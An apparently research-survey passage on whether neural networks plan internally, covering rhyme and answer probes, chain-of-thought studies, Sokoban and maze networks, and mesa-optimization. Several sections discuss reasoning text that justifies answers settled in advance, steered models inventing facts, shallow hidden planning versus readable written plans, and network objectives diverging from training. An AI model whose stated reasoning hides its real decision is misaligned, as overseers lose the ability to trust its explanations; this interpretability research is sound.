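- **Lines cut at several points.** With the first line hidden, researchers would remove one word from the end, then two, then four, and measure how strongly the remainder still favours the planned word. This would separate a stock phrase from a line that the model planned from the start.
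- **Lines on the same subject.** Comparing second lines that share a subject but aim at different rhymes would show how much of the effect comes from the subject.

The test would also have to separate a model's ability to rhyme from its ability to plan, since a model that rarely rhymes produces few endings to study. Outside researchers could run all of this on open models, but not on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the source of the clearest example of a planned line so far.

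## Planning over whole answers and multi-step tasks in language models

In rhyming verse, a language model's target word is about eight tokens away. It is harder to test whether a model represents an answer of hundreds of tokens in advance, because a long answer rarely has a single word that the rest must lead to. Researchers have instead looked for broader signs of planning, such as whether a model's activations predict the length of its answer or its final choice among several options.

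### Preparing for later words

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how much the activations on one token reveal about the tokens after the next one. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New". The researchers copied the activations on "in" at one layer into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model would continue with "New York City". With a prompt trained for this purpose, they recovered the token after the next one about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a guess based on word-pair frequencies.

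The test used only passages where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and the method supplied that token. For example, the model already had "New" when it had to produce "York". The result also shows only that later tokens can be partly predicted from the activations, and the model may not have computed that information for later use.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways such hints could arise. Suppose a text begins "She bought 17 boxes at 4 dollars each and paid". If a model computes 68 while reading "dollars", that doesn't help it predict "each", but it has the total ready a few words later. The researchers call this pre-caching. If the model recognizes at "boxes" that the noun is plural, that helps it choose a verb straight away and, later, choose "they" over "it". The researchers use the term breadcrumbs for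 later benefits like this, which are by-products of work the model needed to do anyway.

Ordinary training can reward both. Let ℓ*ⱼ* be the model's error at position *j*, and let *θᵢ* be the weights as the model uses them at position *i*. The weights are the same at every position, but their effects can be counted separately. Training then adjusts the weights according to the sum

Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ*≥*ᵢ* ∂ℓ*ⱼ* / ∂*θᵢ*

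The terms with *j* = *i* improve the present prediction. Only the terms with *j* > *i* encourage pre-caching, because they change what the model computes now to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the *j* > *i* terms and compared them with normal models.

The first experiment used an artificial task that requires preparation. A two-layer transformer reads a series of random numbers. It usually has to repeat the current number *x*, but sometimes it must output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. The sine of the current number never helps with the current output, and ten sines are hard to compute at once. Normally trained networks computed each sine in advance, even when the sum was required only 1% of the time and about nine in ten of the stored values were never needed. Their scaled error stayed below 0.1. Myopic networks had errors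 between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. A model with GPT-2's architecture had a prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier tokens had an error of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in a family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

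These experiments measure how much preparation improves a model's predictions, which a probe cannot do. But they average over all kinds of text, so they could easily miss preparation that matters only in a few places, such as the line break of a couplet. The models were also much smaller than Gemma-3-27B, the one open model found to rely on a rhyme stored at the line break. Some evidence suggests that ordinary training leaves look-ahead underdeveloped. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) raised a model's accuracy on full-size Sudoku from 12.5% to 35.5% by training it to predict several steps ahead internally before it wrote each answer.

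### Predicting the whole answer from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on a model's activations for the prompt, before it had written anything. The probes predicted six properties of the coming answer:

- its length
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- the animal that a story would introduce
- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasons
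- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual claim correctly

The probes did better than chance on all six and kept some of their accuracy on datasets they had not been trained on. They also predicted the length of an answer much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

These findings are only predictive, and Dong and colleagues leave open whether the representations influence the answer. Beating chance is also weak evidence of planning, because the prompt alone reveals so much about the answer. Even if the model has planned nothing, a probe can predict length because a question about why oceans matter calls for a longer answer than one about a capital city, and it can predict which answers will be wrong by detecting difficult questions. The choice of animal is harder to explain this way, although a story that opens beside a pond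 makes a duck more likely.

The researchers also applied their probes for the animal and for the correctness of an answer at later points. The probes' accuracy fell in the middle of the answer and recovered towards the end. The researchers suggest that a model first outlines its answer, then concentrates on the next few words, and finally returns to the overall aim. But they had trained these probes on the prompt, so the drop might only mean that the model stores the same information in a different form once it starts writing.

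### Stacking blocks

Block-stacking puzzles have definite steps, which makes it easier to say what a plan would contain. In one puzzle, a white block sits on a grey one, and the goal is to put the grey block on a black one. The model must first move the white block to the table, a move that is useful only because it allows the model to move the grey block next.

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on such puzzles, in which each "pick up" and each "stack" counts as a step. The models completed 61% and 63% of the hardest six-step puzzles. The researchers then took 400 correct solutions and trained probes to predict which block each later step would involve. At the first step, a probe identified the sixth step's block with an accuracy of 0.51, and accuracy was higher for nearer steps.

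This is well above what guessing among six colours would give. However, the prompt states the goal, which narrows down the last move, so a probe could do fairly well by reading the goal from the activations. The researchers also looked only at successful solutions, so they could not check whether the predicted steps become harder to decode when a plan fails.

Men and colleagues offer a further experiment as causal evidence. They stopped the model from using the colours in the steps it had already written, then restored one step at a time. Restoring the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24. This shows that earlier steps affect later ones, but a model without look-ahead would also need the earlier steps to track the blocks' current positions. The experiment did not alter any representation of a future step, so the evidence for look-ahead in these models remains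 predictive rather than causal.

How much a probe can read about later tokens also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's activations carry about later tokens. In text generated from a formal grammar, the information faded steadily with distance and mostly concerned the next few tokens. In path-finding problems, the activations carried much more information about distant tokens. This finding too shows only that activations predict later tokens, not that the model uses that information.

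### Answers that precede the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the answer is already settled before the chain of thought begins, the text may be a justification of the answer rather than the reasoning that produced it.

The evidence depends heavily on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On exam questions that mostly test recall, a probe could read the final answer long before a monitor that saw only the text could. On difficult science questions that take several steps, the models seemed to work the answer out as they wrote. Using the probe to decide when to stop the reasoning early saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. This showed that much of the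 text was unnecessary for the answer, which the probe's accuracy alone could not have shown.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found that the answer became readable even later on tasks that models cannot do without writing out the steps. One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. A probe for the answer stayed near 50% accuracy while the model counted, and passed 90% only when the model reached the last digit. Another task was to decide whether two points lie on the same loop, and the answer became readable only after the model had traced a complete path or loop. The researchers got similar results from Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. On easier questions, early activations gave a rough indication of the answer. All of this evidence is predictive, but the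 probe's early failure on the counting task is informative because the probe could read the answer as soon as the model had finished counting.

Two studies also intervened on the models. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) first gave yes-or-no questions to five models that follow instructions but have no special training in reasoning, and measured how well a probe could predict the final answer just before the reasoning began. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the two answers, the probe scored 0.99 or higher for spotting anachronisms and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction, the task where written reasoning helped the models most.

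The researchers then replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed no more than 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But the models could still change an early answer, and every model did so more than half the time when the researchers instead supplied faulty reasoning about anachronisms.

Steering along the probe's direction also changed many answers, and did so more often than steering along random directions of the same size. Sometimes a model invented a fact to support its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Other times it stated correct facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. But Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token it wrote, including the answer, so they may have pushed it towards a "yes" or "no" at the end without changing any earlier decision. Steering had little effect on the one reasoning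 model they tested.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the decision with a score above 0.9 on the same scale. The probes' accuracy dropped early in the reasoning and then recovered. Because the researchers trained a separate probe for each point in the text, a change in how the model stores the decision is less likely to explain the drop here than in the study by Dong and colleagues.

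The researchers computed the average difference between the activations before tool calls and before other responses, and used it to steer the models. The table shows how often the decision changed at the strongest setting. Each figure is based on 100 cases.

| Model | Set of test questions | From tool call to no call | From no call to tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
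| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the decision, so the effect is specific to tool calls. The reasoning often adapted to the new decision. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

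These results show that the direction influences the decision, but not that the models had decided before they began to reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from activations before the reasoning, but applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. With reasoning switched off, the same steering produced tool calls in 29% of the When2Call cases for Qwen3-4B, compared with 62% with reasoning on. If steering reversed a decision the model had already made, the reasoning should not have made such a difference. Either the longer text gave the steering more tokens to act on, or the reasoning itself led the model to make the call.

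A stricter test would change activations only before the first reasoning token. Maar and colleagues did something similar for short answers by steering only at the question mark. A positive result in a reasoning model would show that the model represents its conclusion in advance, but not that it also represents the steps of the argument leading to it.

### How many steps fit into one forward pass

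In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured hidden planning more directly, using a puzzle in which several paths of equal length lead away from a starting point. The model receives a list of all the connections and the end point of one path, and must immediately name the first point on that path. All the first points look alike, so the model can beat chance only by tracing the connections between the start and the end.

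| Model | Longest path it could handle |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained only on this puzzle | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after training on the puzzle | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, given examples but no extra training | 7 steps |
| Models trained to write out each step | 20 steps, the longest tried |

The first three rows use a lenient standard, counting any length at which a model did reliably better than chance. The researchers switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning so that it had to answer in one forward pass. Attention patterns in the small transformer suggest it works backward from the end point, but the researchers did not confirm this with an intervention.

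The limit seems to come mainly from what models learn in training. Models trained on paths of six, seven or eight steps never beat chance, but models trained on five-step paths could solve some puzzles with up to eight steps. Training rewarded only the correct final answer, so a model that traced four steps out of six learned nothing from its partial success. Earlier work that mixed easy and hard puzzles had taught small transformers to trace at least 15 steps in one forward pass, so a single pass can hold a longer search than models usually learn to do.

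### Hidden plans and written plans

Maar and colleagues call planning implicit when the plan exists only in a model's activations, and explicit when the model writes it down. Explicit plans can be much longer because each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next forward pass. For example, a model can trace a 20-step path backward in writing by repeatedly finding the point that leads to the one it just wrote, so no single pass has to look back more than one step.

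Written plans can also be much more general. A model can write down two routes for a journey, find that one arrives too late for the last train, and choose the other. It can plan a proof or a computer program the same way. Together, the model and its text can meet the full definition of planning, even though each forward pass might only recall a timetable or compare two numbers.

A long written plan is therefore not evidence that the network searches internally, and a limit of five or seven steps in one forward pass does not limit the plans a model can carry out in text. Some hidden planning may fall between these cases, because a model can compute something while it processes one token and use it many tokens later without writing it down. Wu and colleagues found signs of this pre-caching in multiplication, where it seemed to let a model use meaningless filler tokens before the answer. The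 path-finding puzzle required an immediate answer, so it does not show how far a model could plan internally while it writes about something else.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis argue that if hidden planning is shallow, models will have to write out their longer plans, where people can read them. This is plausible for tasks that need many dependent steps, such as the counting task or the 20-step paths. The argument gives less assurance about simple decisions, such as whether to call a tool, because a model can make them in a single forward pass and then explain them with reasons that played no part in them.

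## Does the planning work outside the task it was trained on?

A network that plans may have learned a procedure that works only on the kind of problem it was trained on. Researchers can test this by enlarging the problem, changing it in ways that never occurred in training, moving the network to a different environment, or giving it a different goal. A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a warehouse cart that traces routes on a stored map might handle a building twice the size but fail in one with ramps.

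### Larger Sokoban boards

The Sokoban network was trained on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer wall. Most of it can process a board of any size, because it applies the same small blocks of weights to every square. Only the final layers, which turn the activations into a move, need a board of the original size. In their probe study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these layers with probes that read the next move from every square, and used a simple formula to combine the readings into one choice. They fitted the formula on 3,000 ordinary levels and left the rest of the network unchanged.

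They then tried it on a public collection of Sokoban levels:

| Size of level | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No side longer than 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels the network solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of a training level. The fall in the share of levels solved doesn't measure the effect of size alone, because the levels also differ in difficulty. The network solved 87% of a set made for children and none of several sets that the researchers themselves found hard. The new output stage may also have caused some failures, since it chose moves with only 78% accuracy on medium-difficulty levels.

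To separate size from difficulty, the researchers built long but simple levels in which the agent pushes boxes through zig-zag lanes. The network solved these levels at sizes up to 15 × 15 and failed at every larger size, no matter how many thinking steps it had, so a lack of thinking time doesn't explain the failures.

The later study of the network's weights traced the failure to the marks, which get weaker each time the network extends a route. On a 40 × 40 level, they faded out after 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained on small boards, which never required it to sustain a longer route. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25, as well as the 40 × 40 level, which has a dead end the network must back out of. They give the factor as 1.4 in the main text, but in the appendix they attribute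 the success to 1.2 and show the network stuck in a loop on the same level at 1.4.

A simplified calculation suggests why the size of the factor matters. If a mark keeps 85% of its strength with each square, it has 9% left after 15 squares and 0.15% after 40. A factor of 1.2 raises the 85% to 102%, so the mark no longer fades. A factor of 1.4 raises it to 119%, so every mark grows, including marks on wrong routes that the network should erase.

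The network's method of extending routes therefore works on larger boards, but training tuned its strength to small ones. If the network had memorized layouts, it would be hard to explain why one multiplication helps so much. Still, the researchers had to make the adjustment themselves, and the adjusted network fails in the same way on even larger boards.

### Search in a fixed number of layers

The Sokoban network can keep extending a route for as long as it runs, but a transformer uses each of its layers once per forward pass, which limits how many steps it can compute before it produces an output.

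Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found this limit in a network whose algorithm they could describe in detail. They trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in 16-node trees. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by a goal at the end of a branch and then the root. The network has to write out the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

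The first step requires look-ahead, because the root can have two branches and only one leads to the goal. The network finds the right one by working backward. Suppose the path runs 3 → 7 → 2 → 11 → 5:

| Layer | What the network computes |
|---|---|
| 1 | It combines the two ends of each connection and copies the goal, 5, to the position where it will write its answer. |
| 2 | It finds 11, the node above 5. |
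| 3 | It finds 2, the node above 11. |
| 4 | It finds 7, the node above 2. This is the correct first step from the root. |

To test this account, the researchers replaced the output of a layer's attention head with its output on another tree that had the same node at the height this layer should have reached. If the head passes on only the identity of that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For goals up to five steps away, the network performed nearly as well as before.

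This method can trace at most five steps, because the first of the network's six layers only prepares the connections. For longer paths, the network also traces short stretches at other positions in the prompt and joins them at the end. When this isn't enough, it uses a heuristic that checks whether the possible next nodes are the ends of branches.

In principle, joining stretches can raise the limit considerably. If every layer after the first joined two stretches of equal length, the length would double with each layer, and five layers could cover 2⁵ = 32 steps. The number of layers would still set a maximum, and the network would have to learn this more efficient method during training. The chess network has 15 layers and seems to look ahead no more than about seven moves. It may face a similar limit, but nobody has shown that its depth is the reason.

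Writing out intermediate steps avoids the limit. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses the same kind of task mathematically for one-layer transformers. The model needs only one look-up per written step to go from the goal to the root, because every node has one parent. Going from the root to the goal is harder because a node can have several children, so the model first writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it.

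### Running the same layers again

Recurrence loosens the limit on successive updates without requiring the network to write out intermediate steps. A network with *L* layers that runs them *T* times can make up to *L* × *T* successive updates, and *T* can grow with the problem. Each thinking step gives the Sokoban network nine more updates, but its failure on the zig-zag levels shows that extra updates help only if the network preserves its plan while making them.

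The planning in some maze networks also works on mazes larger than those they trained on. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, studied networks that take a picture of a maze and produce a picture of the solution. One network trained only on 9 × 9 mazes ran its recurrent layers 3,000 times and solved every test maze, up to 99 × 99. A second network, designed to run until its activations settle, did less well above 59 × 59.

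Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, tested whether recurrence also helps transformers search further. Their puzzles consist of statements such as "A is B", each linking one item to another. Given a starting item and two candidates, the model must decide which candidate the links lead to. Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a four-layer transformer on puzzles that needed three to six links, then tested them on puzzles that needed seven to twelve.

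| What the model does before answering | Result on the longer puzzles |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Poor |
| Processes six identical filler tokens | Poor |
| Writes out the chain of links | Worst |
| Feeds its final activations back in as input, six times | Second best |
| Does the same, but must answer from those six sets of activations alone | Best |

All versions except the first had done well on the shorter puzzles, but the first three had relied largely on shortcuts. In the training puzzles, for instance, the correct candidate tended to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. When Cheng and Zhang reversed this difference without changing the answer, accuracy changed sharply for the first two versions but much less for the recurrent ones.

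The best version seems to have learned a search. Cheng and Zhang swapped two links in a puzzle so that the other candidate became correct, then copied one set of fed-back activations from the altered puzzle into a run on the original. Copying an early set could change the answer when the swap was near the start of the chain, but only later sets had this effect when it was further along. This pattern fits a model that keeps a record of the items it has reached and adds to it at each step. An attention head looks up where the links lead, and a later part of the same layer helps to add the results to the record. Eight of the model's 20 components reproduced 90.9% of its choices on the longer puzzles, compared with 55.8% for eight chosen at random. One step can cover more than one link, which helps explain how six steps can be enough for twelve links.

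The version that wrote out its reasoning did worst, even though other models have traced 20-step paths in writing. This is probably because it wrote forward from the starting item, and choosing the first link already requires a search. Instead of searching, the model relied on a shortcut, preferring items with few incoming and many outgoing links. A model that writes backward along a single path doesn't have to choose between links.

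The longer test puzzles all have 28 items and 38 links, so the experiment shows that the search can follow a path further, but not that it works on larger networks of links. The models are also tiny, and it is unclear whether large language models would learn the same procedure.

### Altered puzzles

A network that succeeds on larger problems may still fail on altered ones. Every training maze had only one exit from its start. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more exits, the network that had solved every 99 × 99 maze failed on 28% of 9 × 9 mazes. Adding loops, so that more than one route led to the end, lowered its accuracy sharply, and running it for longer didn't help.

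The network may have failed on mazes with loops because it had learned to fill in dead ends, a method that researchers had already found in a recurrent maze network. This method fails on loops because a loop has no dead end to fill. The network's output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of about 143,000 test mazes, including mazes with loops. But the network had learned only an approximation, because it also failed on some mazes whose start has several exits, which dead-end filling can solve. Including even a small share of mazes with loops in the training data greatly improved performance on such mazes, but did not help the networks generalize to larger mazes.

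Bush and colleagues altered Sokoban levels in four ways and used probes to follow the network's plan for the boxes. They show five examples of each:

| Change to the level | What happened to the plan |
|---|---|
| The agent is missing from the board | The network still planned routes from boxes to targets, though in some levels it later lost them. |
| There are five or six boxes instead of four | The network planned routes for the extra boxes too. |
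| A wall appears and blocks a planned route | The network found another route in all five levels. |
| A wall disappears and opens a better route | The network switched to the better route in three of the five levels. |

The most informative levels have no agent, so no move can have any effect. The network had never seen such a board, yet it still connected boxes to targets. This fits the finding that routes begin to grow at the boxes and targets. All the examples come from handmade levels that the researchers selected, so they show that the network can plan in these conditions, but not how reliably.

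Bush and colleagues suggest that the network sometimes ignores a new opening because it treats its existing route as complete. The pruning mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues found in a similar network may explain this. A new wall would trigger pruning, but a new opening does not weaken the old route, which may keep suppressing alternatives.

### Other environments

None of these studies tested a trained Sokoban network on another game. They trained new networks instead, which can show how often training produces planning but not whether one network's planning works in a game it wasn't trained on.

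Within Sokoban, the planning mechanism recurs across training runs. In a revised version of their study of the weights, Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and plan-extension kernels in four more DRC(3,3) networks that they had trained separately. Most of the four also had the competition between directions that selects a route.

Bush and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a more common type of network, with 24 blocks of layers and no memory. Probes for the boxes' routes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth. The network seems to refine its plan from layer to layer, much as the DRC does from tick to tick. Steering the network with the probes' patterns also changed its behaviour, and this worked best in the first block. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. In two of the four levels they show, the network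 had not found a working plan by the tenth block.

The researchers also trained a new DRC(3,3) on a second environment, Mini PacMan, a game in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The probe for the agent's path that had worked in Sokoban detected little here. After some experimentation, they found probes that could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded paths were mostly connected and often led to a pill that makes the ghosts edible or to a ghost the agent could eat.

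This evidence is weaker than the Sokoban results. It consists of probes and inspected examples, without the interventions that showed the Sokoban plans affect behaviour. The researchers also settled on the 16-step version after their first choice failed, which makes a chance finding more likely. If the agent does plan, it seems to do so differently, aiming for a nearby target and often changing large parts of its route.

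Bush and colleagues describe the Sokoban algorithm as domain-specific. Sokoban suits a search from both ends because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start, and many environments have no equivalent. The weights that extend routes also encode how a pushed box moves, which would be of little use in a game without boxes. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

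The proposed help-mate experiment would test this in the chess network, but nobody has reported running it. Language models are harder to classify because their training text already contains verse, computer code and much else. A model that plans in both verse and code is therefore not planning in a new environment, and it may use separate mechanisms for each, as Gemma2 9B seems to do for rhymes and articles.

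### Other goals

Researchers have redirected the maze-solving mouse to new places and language models to new words, but nobody has redirected either towards a different kind of goal. Interventions on the Sokoban network have changed only its routes.

The path-finding transformers accept a different starting point or destination in every prompt, but these also varied throughout training, so this is part of the task they learned. A harder test would be to prompt them for a kind of path that training never rewarded, such as the longest path or one that avoids a certain node.

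The table covers all four kinds of test. "Untested" includes cases where a network performed well on unfamiliar problems but nobody checked whether it was planning. Researchers have not yet found look-ahead in the maze-solving mouse, so its results in the table concern navigation.

| System | Larger problems | Altered problems | Other environments | Other goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess network (Leela) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
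| Sokoban network (DRC) | Shown for moderately larger boards; shown not to hold for long routes unless researchers scale the weights | Shown in selected examples | Untested; the Mini PacMan agent is a separate network | Untested |
| Maze-solving mouse | Untested | Shown for finding its way when the cheese moves; shown not to hold for reliably reaching the cheese | Untested | Shown for new locations; untested for new objects |
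| Language models | Shown for hidden path-finding a few steps longer than in training | Untested | Untested | Shown for new target words; untested for other aims |
| Path-finding transformer (Brinkmann and colleagues) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Recurrent maze network (Knutson and colleagues) | Shown up to 99 × 99 | Shown not to hold for loops or, in many mazes, for starts with several exits | Untested | Untested |
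| Recurrent transformer (Cheng and Zhang) | Shown for paths up to twice as long | Shown when misleading cues replace helpful ones | Untested | Untested |

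## Do these networks pursue objectives of their own?

Nobody has given any of these networks a new kind of goal, so it is unclear whether they have the kind of objective that mesa-optimization requires. A mesa-optimizer must search among options and score them against an objective that it explicitly represents. The term refers to the whole network, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a second agent emerging inside it.

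| Network | Does it search among options? | Does it score them? | Does it represent the objective separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess network (Leela) | Partly. It represents two rival lines, but they may meet only at the output. | Unclear. It estimates its chance of winning, but nobody has shown that this estimate decides between lines. | Nobody has found such a representation. |
| Sokoban network | Yes, at least between routes for one box. | Loosely. The marks that represent a route also serve as its score. | Partly. It stores the positions of the targets, but its weights determine what to do about them. |
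| Maze-solving mouse | No evidence | No evidence | Partly. It stores the position of the cheese, which may be only a belief. |
| Language models writing verse | Weak evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" and "habit" at once. | No evidence that a model compares the lines these words would lead to. | Partly. Researchers can replace the target word. |

Some of these answers are judgement calls because the definition is loose. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that the definition relies on the word "search", which has some clear examples but no clear boundary. "Explicitly represented" is just as vague. The Sokoban network comes closest to meeting all three conditions, so it is the best case for testing the definition.

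### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

When Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019, nobody had an example of a network that had become an optimizer through training. By 2023, some researchers had argued that transformers internally fit a line to the examples in their prompts, which would be a kind of optimization. Taufeeque and colleagues object that fitting a line is not the behaviour of an agent, and they present their Sokoban network as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

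They argue that the marks in the path channels work much like a Q function, which estimates how good each action would be in each situation. Targets give positive values to the moves that lead towards them, obstacles give negative values, and the network favours the move with the highest value.

These values include no penalty for a route's length, unlike the reward used to train the network. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign because the network usually takes short routes anyway.

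Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a network's mesa-objective, which it uses internally to choose among options, from its behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from its actions. Someone who watched the Sokoban network play ordinary levels would infer that its objective favours short solutions. The difference appeared only when researchers wrote two half-finished routes into the network's memory. An objective inferred from behaviour can therefore misdescribe the network's internal computation, even in a network this simple.

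The same facts also support the opposite reading. If the network takes short routes because of how quickly marks spread, its apparent goal comes partly from its procedure. The competition between directions is also biased, because "down" reinforces itself more strongly than "right". This bias settles ties between equally good routes, even though both earn the same reward. The network's scores alone are therefore not enough to determine what it pursues.

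There is also no obvious way to give the network a different objective. Eight channels mostly record where the targets are, and editing them might send a box to another square, much as editing the cheese channels redirects the mouse. But no stored position represents a goal such as keeping boxes off the targets or lining up all four boxes along a wall. To give the network either goal, someone would have to change the weights that start routes beside targets. They would also have to change the heuristics that avoid unsolvable positions, because pushing a box into a corner is a mistake only if the box has to end up somewhere else.

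The two readings describe the same mechanism but differ in what it takes for an objective to be "explicitly represented". The Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer if it is enough that researchers can read a value signal from its activations, but at best a partial example if the objective must be separate enough to replace. The stricter reading matters more for arguments about risk, because Hubinger and colleagues worry most about optimizers whose objectives and procedures carry over to the real world, and this network's values apply only to moves on a grid.

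### Playing to win without a stored goal

Jenner doubts that the chess network has a replaceable objective either. In personal reflections that his co-authors may not share, he writes that any search in Leela would be specific to chess and would probably involve many chess heuristics. It could also work without the network representing winning as a goal. For example, a component that favours moves leading to checkmate helps Leela win even if no other part of the network represents that goal.

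Researchers can retarget a search only if it has what Jenner calls a "goal slot", a place where they can put in a different objective. He did not look for one in Leela, but his informed guess is that the network is "quite unlikely" to have a search with one. Leela's estimate of its winning chances may not serve as an objective, because the network computes it alongside its move and may not use it to choose the move.

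One reader answered that safety researchers might not need to find an explicit objective. If they could read the future actions an AI system was counting on, they could tell whether it was planning a coup, whatever form its goals took. Jenner agreed that his post may have overstated the importance of explicit objectives, but said that chess is an unusually easy case, because much stronger programs can show which line is correct and the researchers could select positions where Leela was probably considering it. For an AI system acting in the world, there may be no examples where anyone knows the true reason for an action. Jenner also conceded that his results could not distinguish a network that is trying to win from one pursuing something else that usually coincides with winning.

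### Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search

A goal slot would be valuable because it might offer a direct way to align an AI system. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept of what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find its internal search process.
3. Make that concept the goal of the search.

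This would solve what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem, in which a network's own objective differs from the one it was trained on, because researchers would set the objective themselves. They would still have to decide what it should be, and Wentworth thinks the method is too fragile for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects researchers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting before it is fully formed.

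The proposal assumes that the system has a usable concept of the desired goal and that its search can use it as a target. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* (2024) explains that, even if both assumptions are true, researchers must still both find the part of the network that sets the goal and learn how the network would encode the new goal.

In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth describes this kind of search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. The process does not have to list complete plans and discard the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the shops first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near where they will be, and leaves the exact route for later.

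Such a search is retargetable because it can break a problem into parts and run again on each one. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it might first plan a drive to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different destination. Wentworth expects training to favour this kind of search because one reusable procedure takes fewer parameters than many specialized ones. Many heuristics would also be reusable, since they depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a rough guide to how far away any destination is.

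Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that training does not select for internal search, found much of this persuasive. But he noted that reusing a procedure on subproblems is an advantage mainly for recurrent networks, and most language models are transformers. He also rejected the argument from compactness, because training tends to favour small weights, which does not necessarily mean a short description of the algorithm. He argued that if large models had so many parameters to spare, researchers should be able to compress GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but performance drops sharply after a factor of about two. Another commenter thought that small weights and simple algorithms might be closely related.

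### Would the heuristics still work for another goal?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the discussion of Wentworth's proposal. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of its ability lies in the part that generates them. If that part has learned to generate plans for one goal, changing how the model chooses among them may have little effect.

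Another participant used the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Its search would work for any goal, such as having as many pawns as possible, but its speed comes from heuristics that judge whether a position is winning. Those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would be useless for collecting pawns. Without new heuristics, built almost from scratch, the search would be far too slow to compete.

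Wentworth replied that a general system could generate heuristics for new goals by temporarily ignoring some of a problem's constraints, such as ignoring a maze's walls to get the straight-line distance. Shah eventually accepted that a trained system could contain a search that calls itself on subproblems, and he saw no strong reason why retargeting that search would fail. He still expected real systems to be more closely fitted to their training tasks, with search playing a smaller role.

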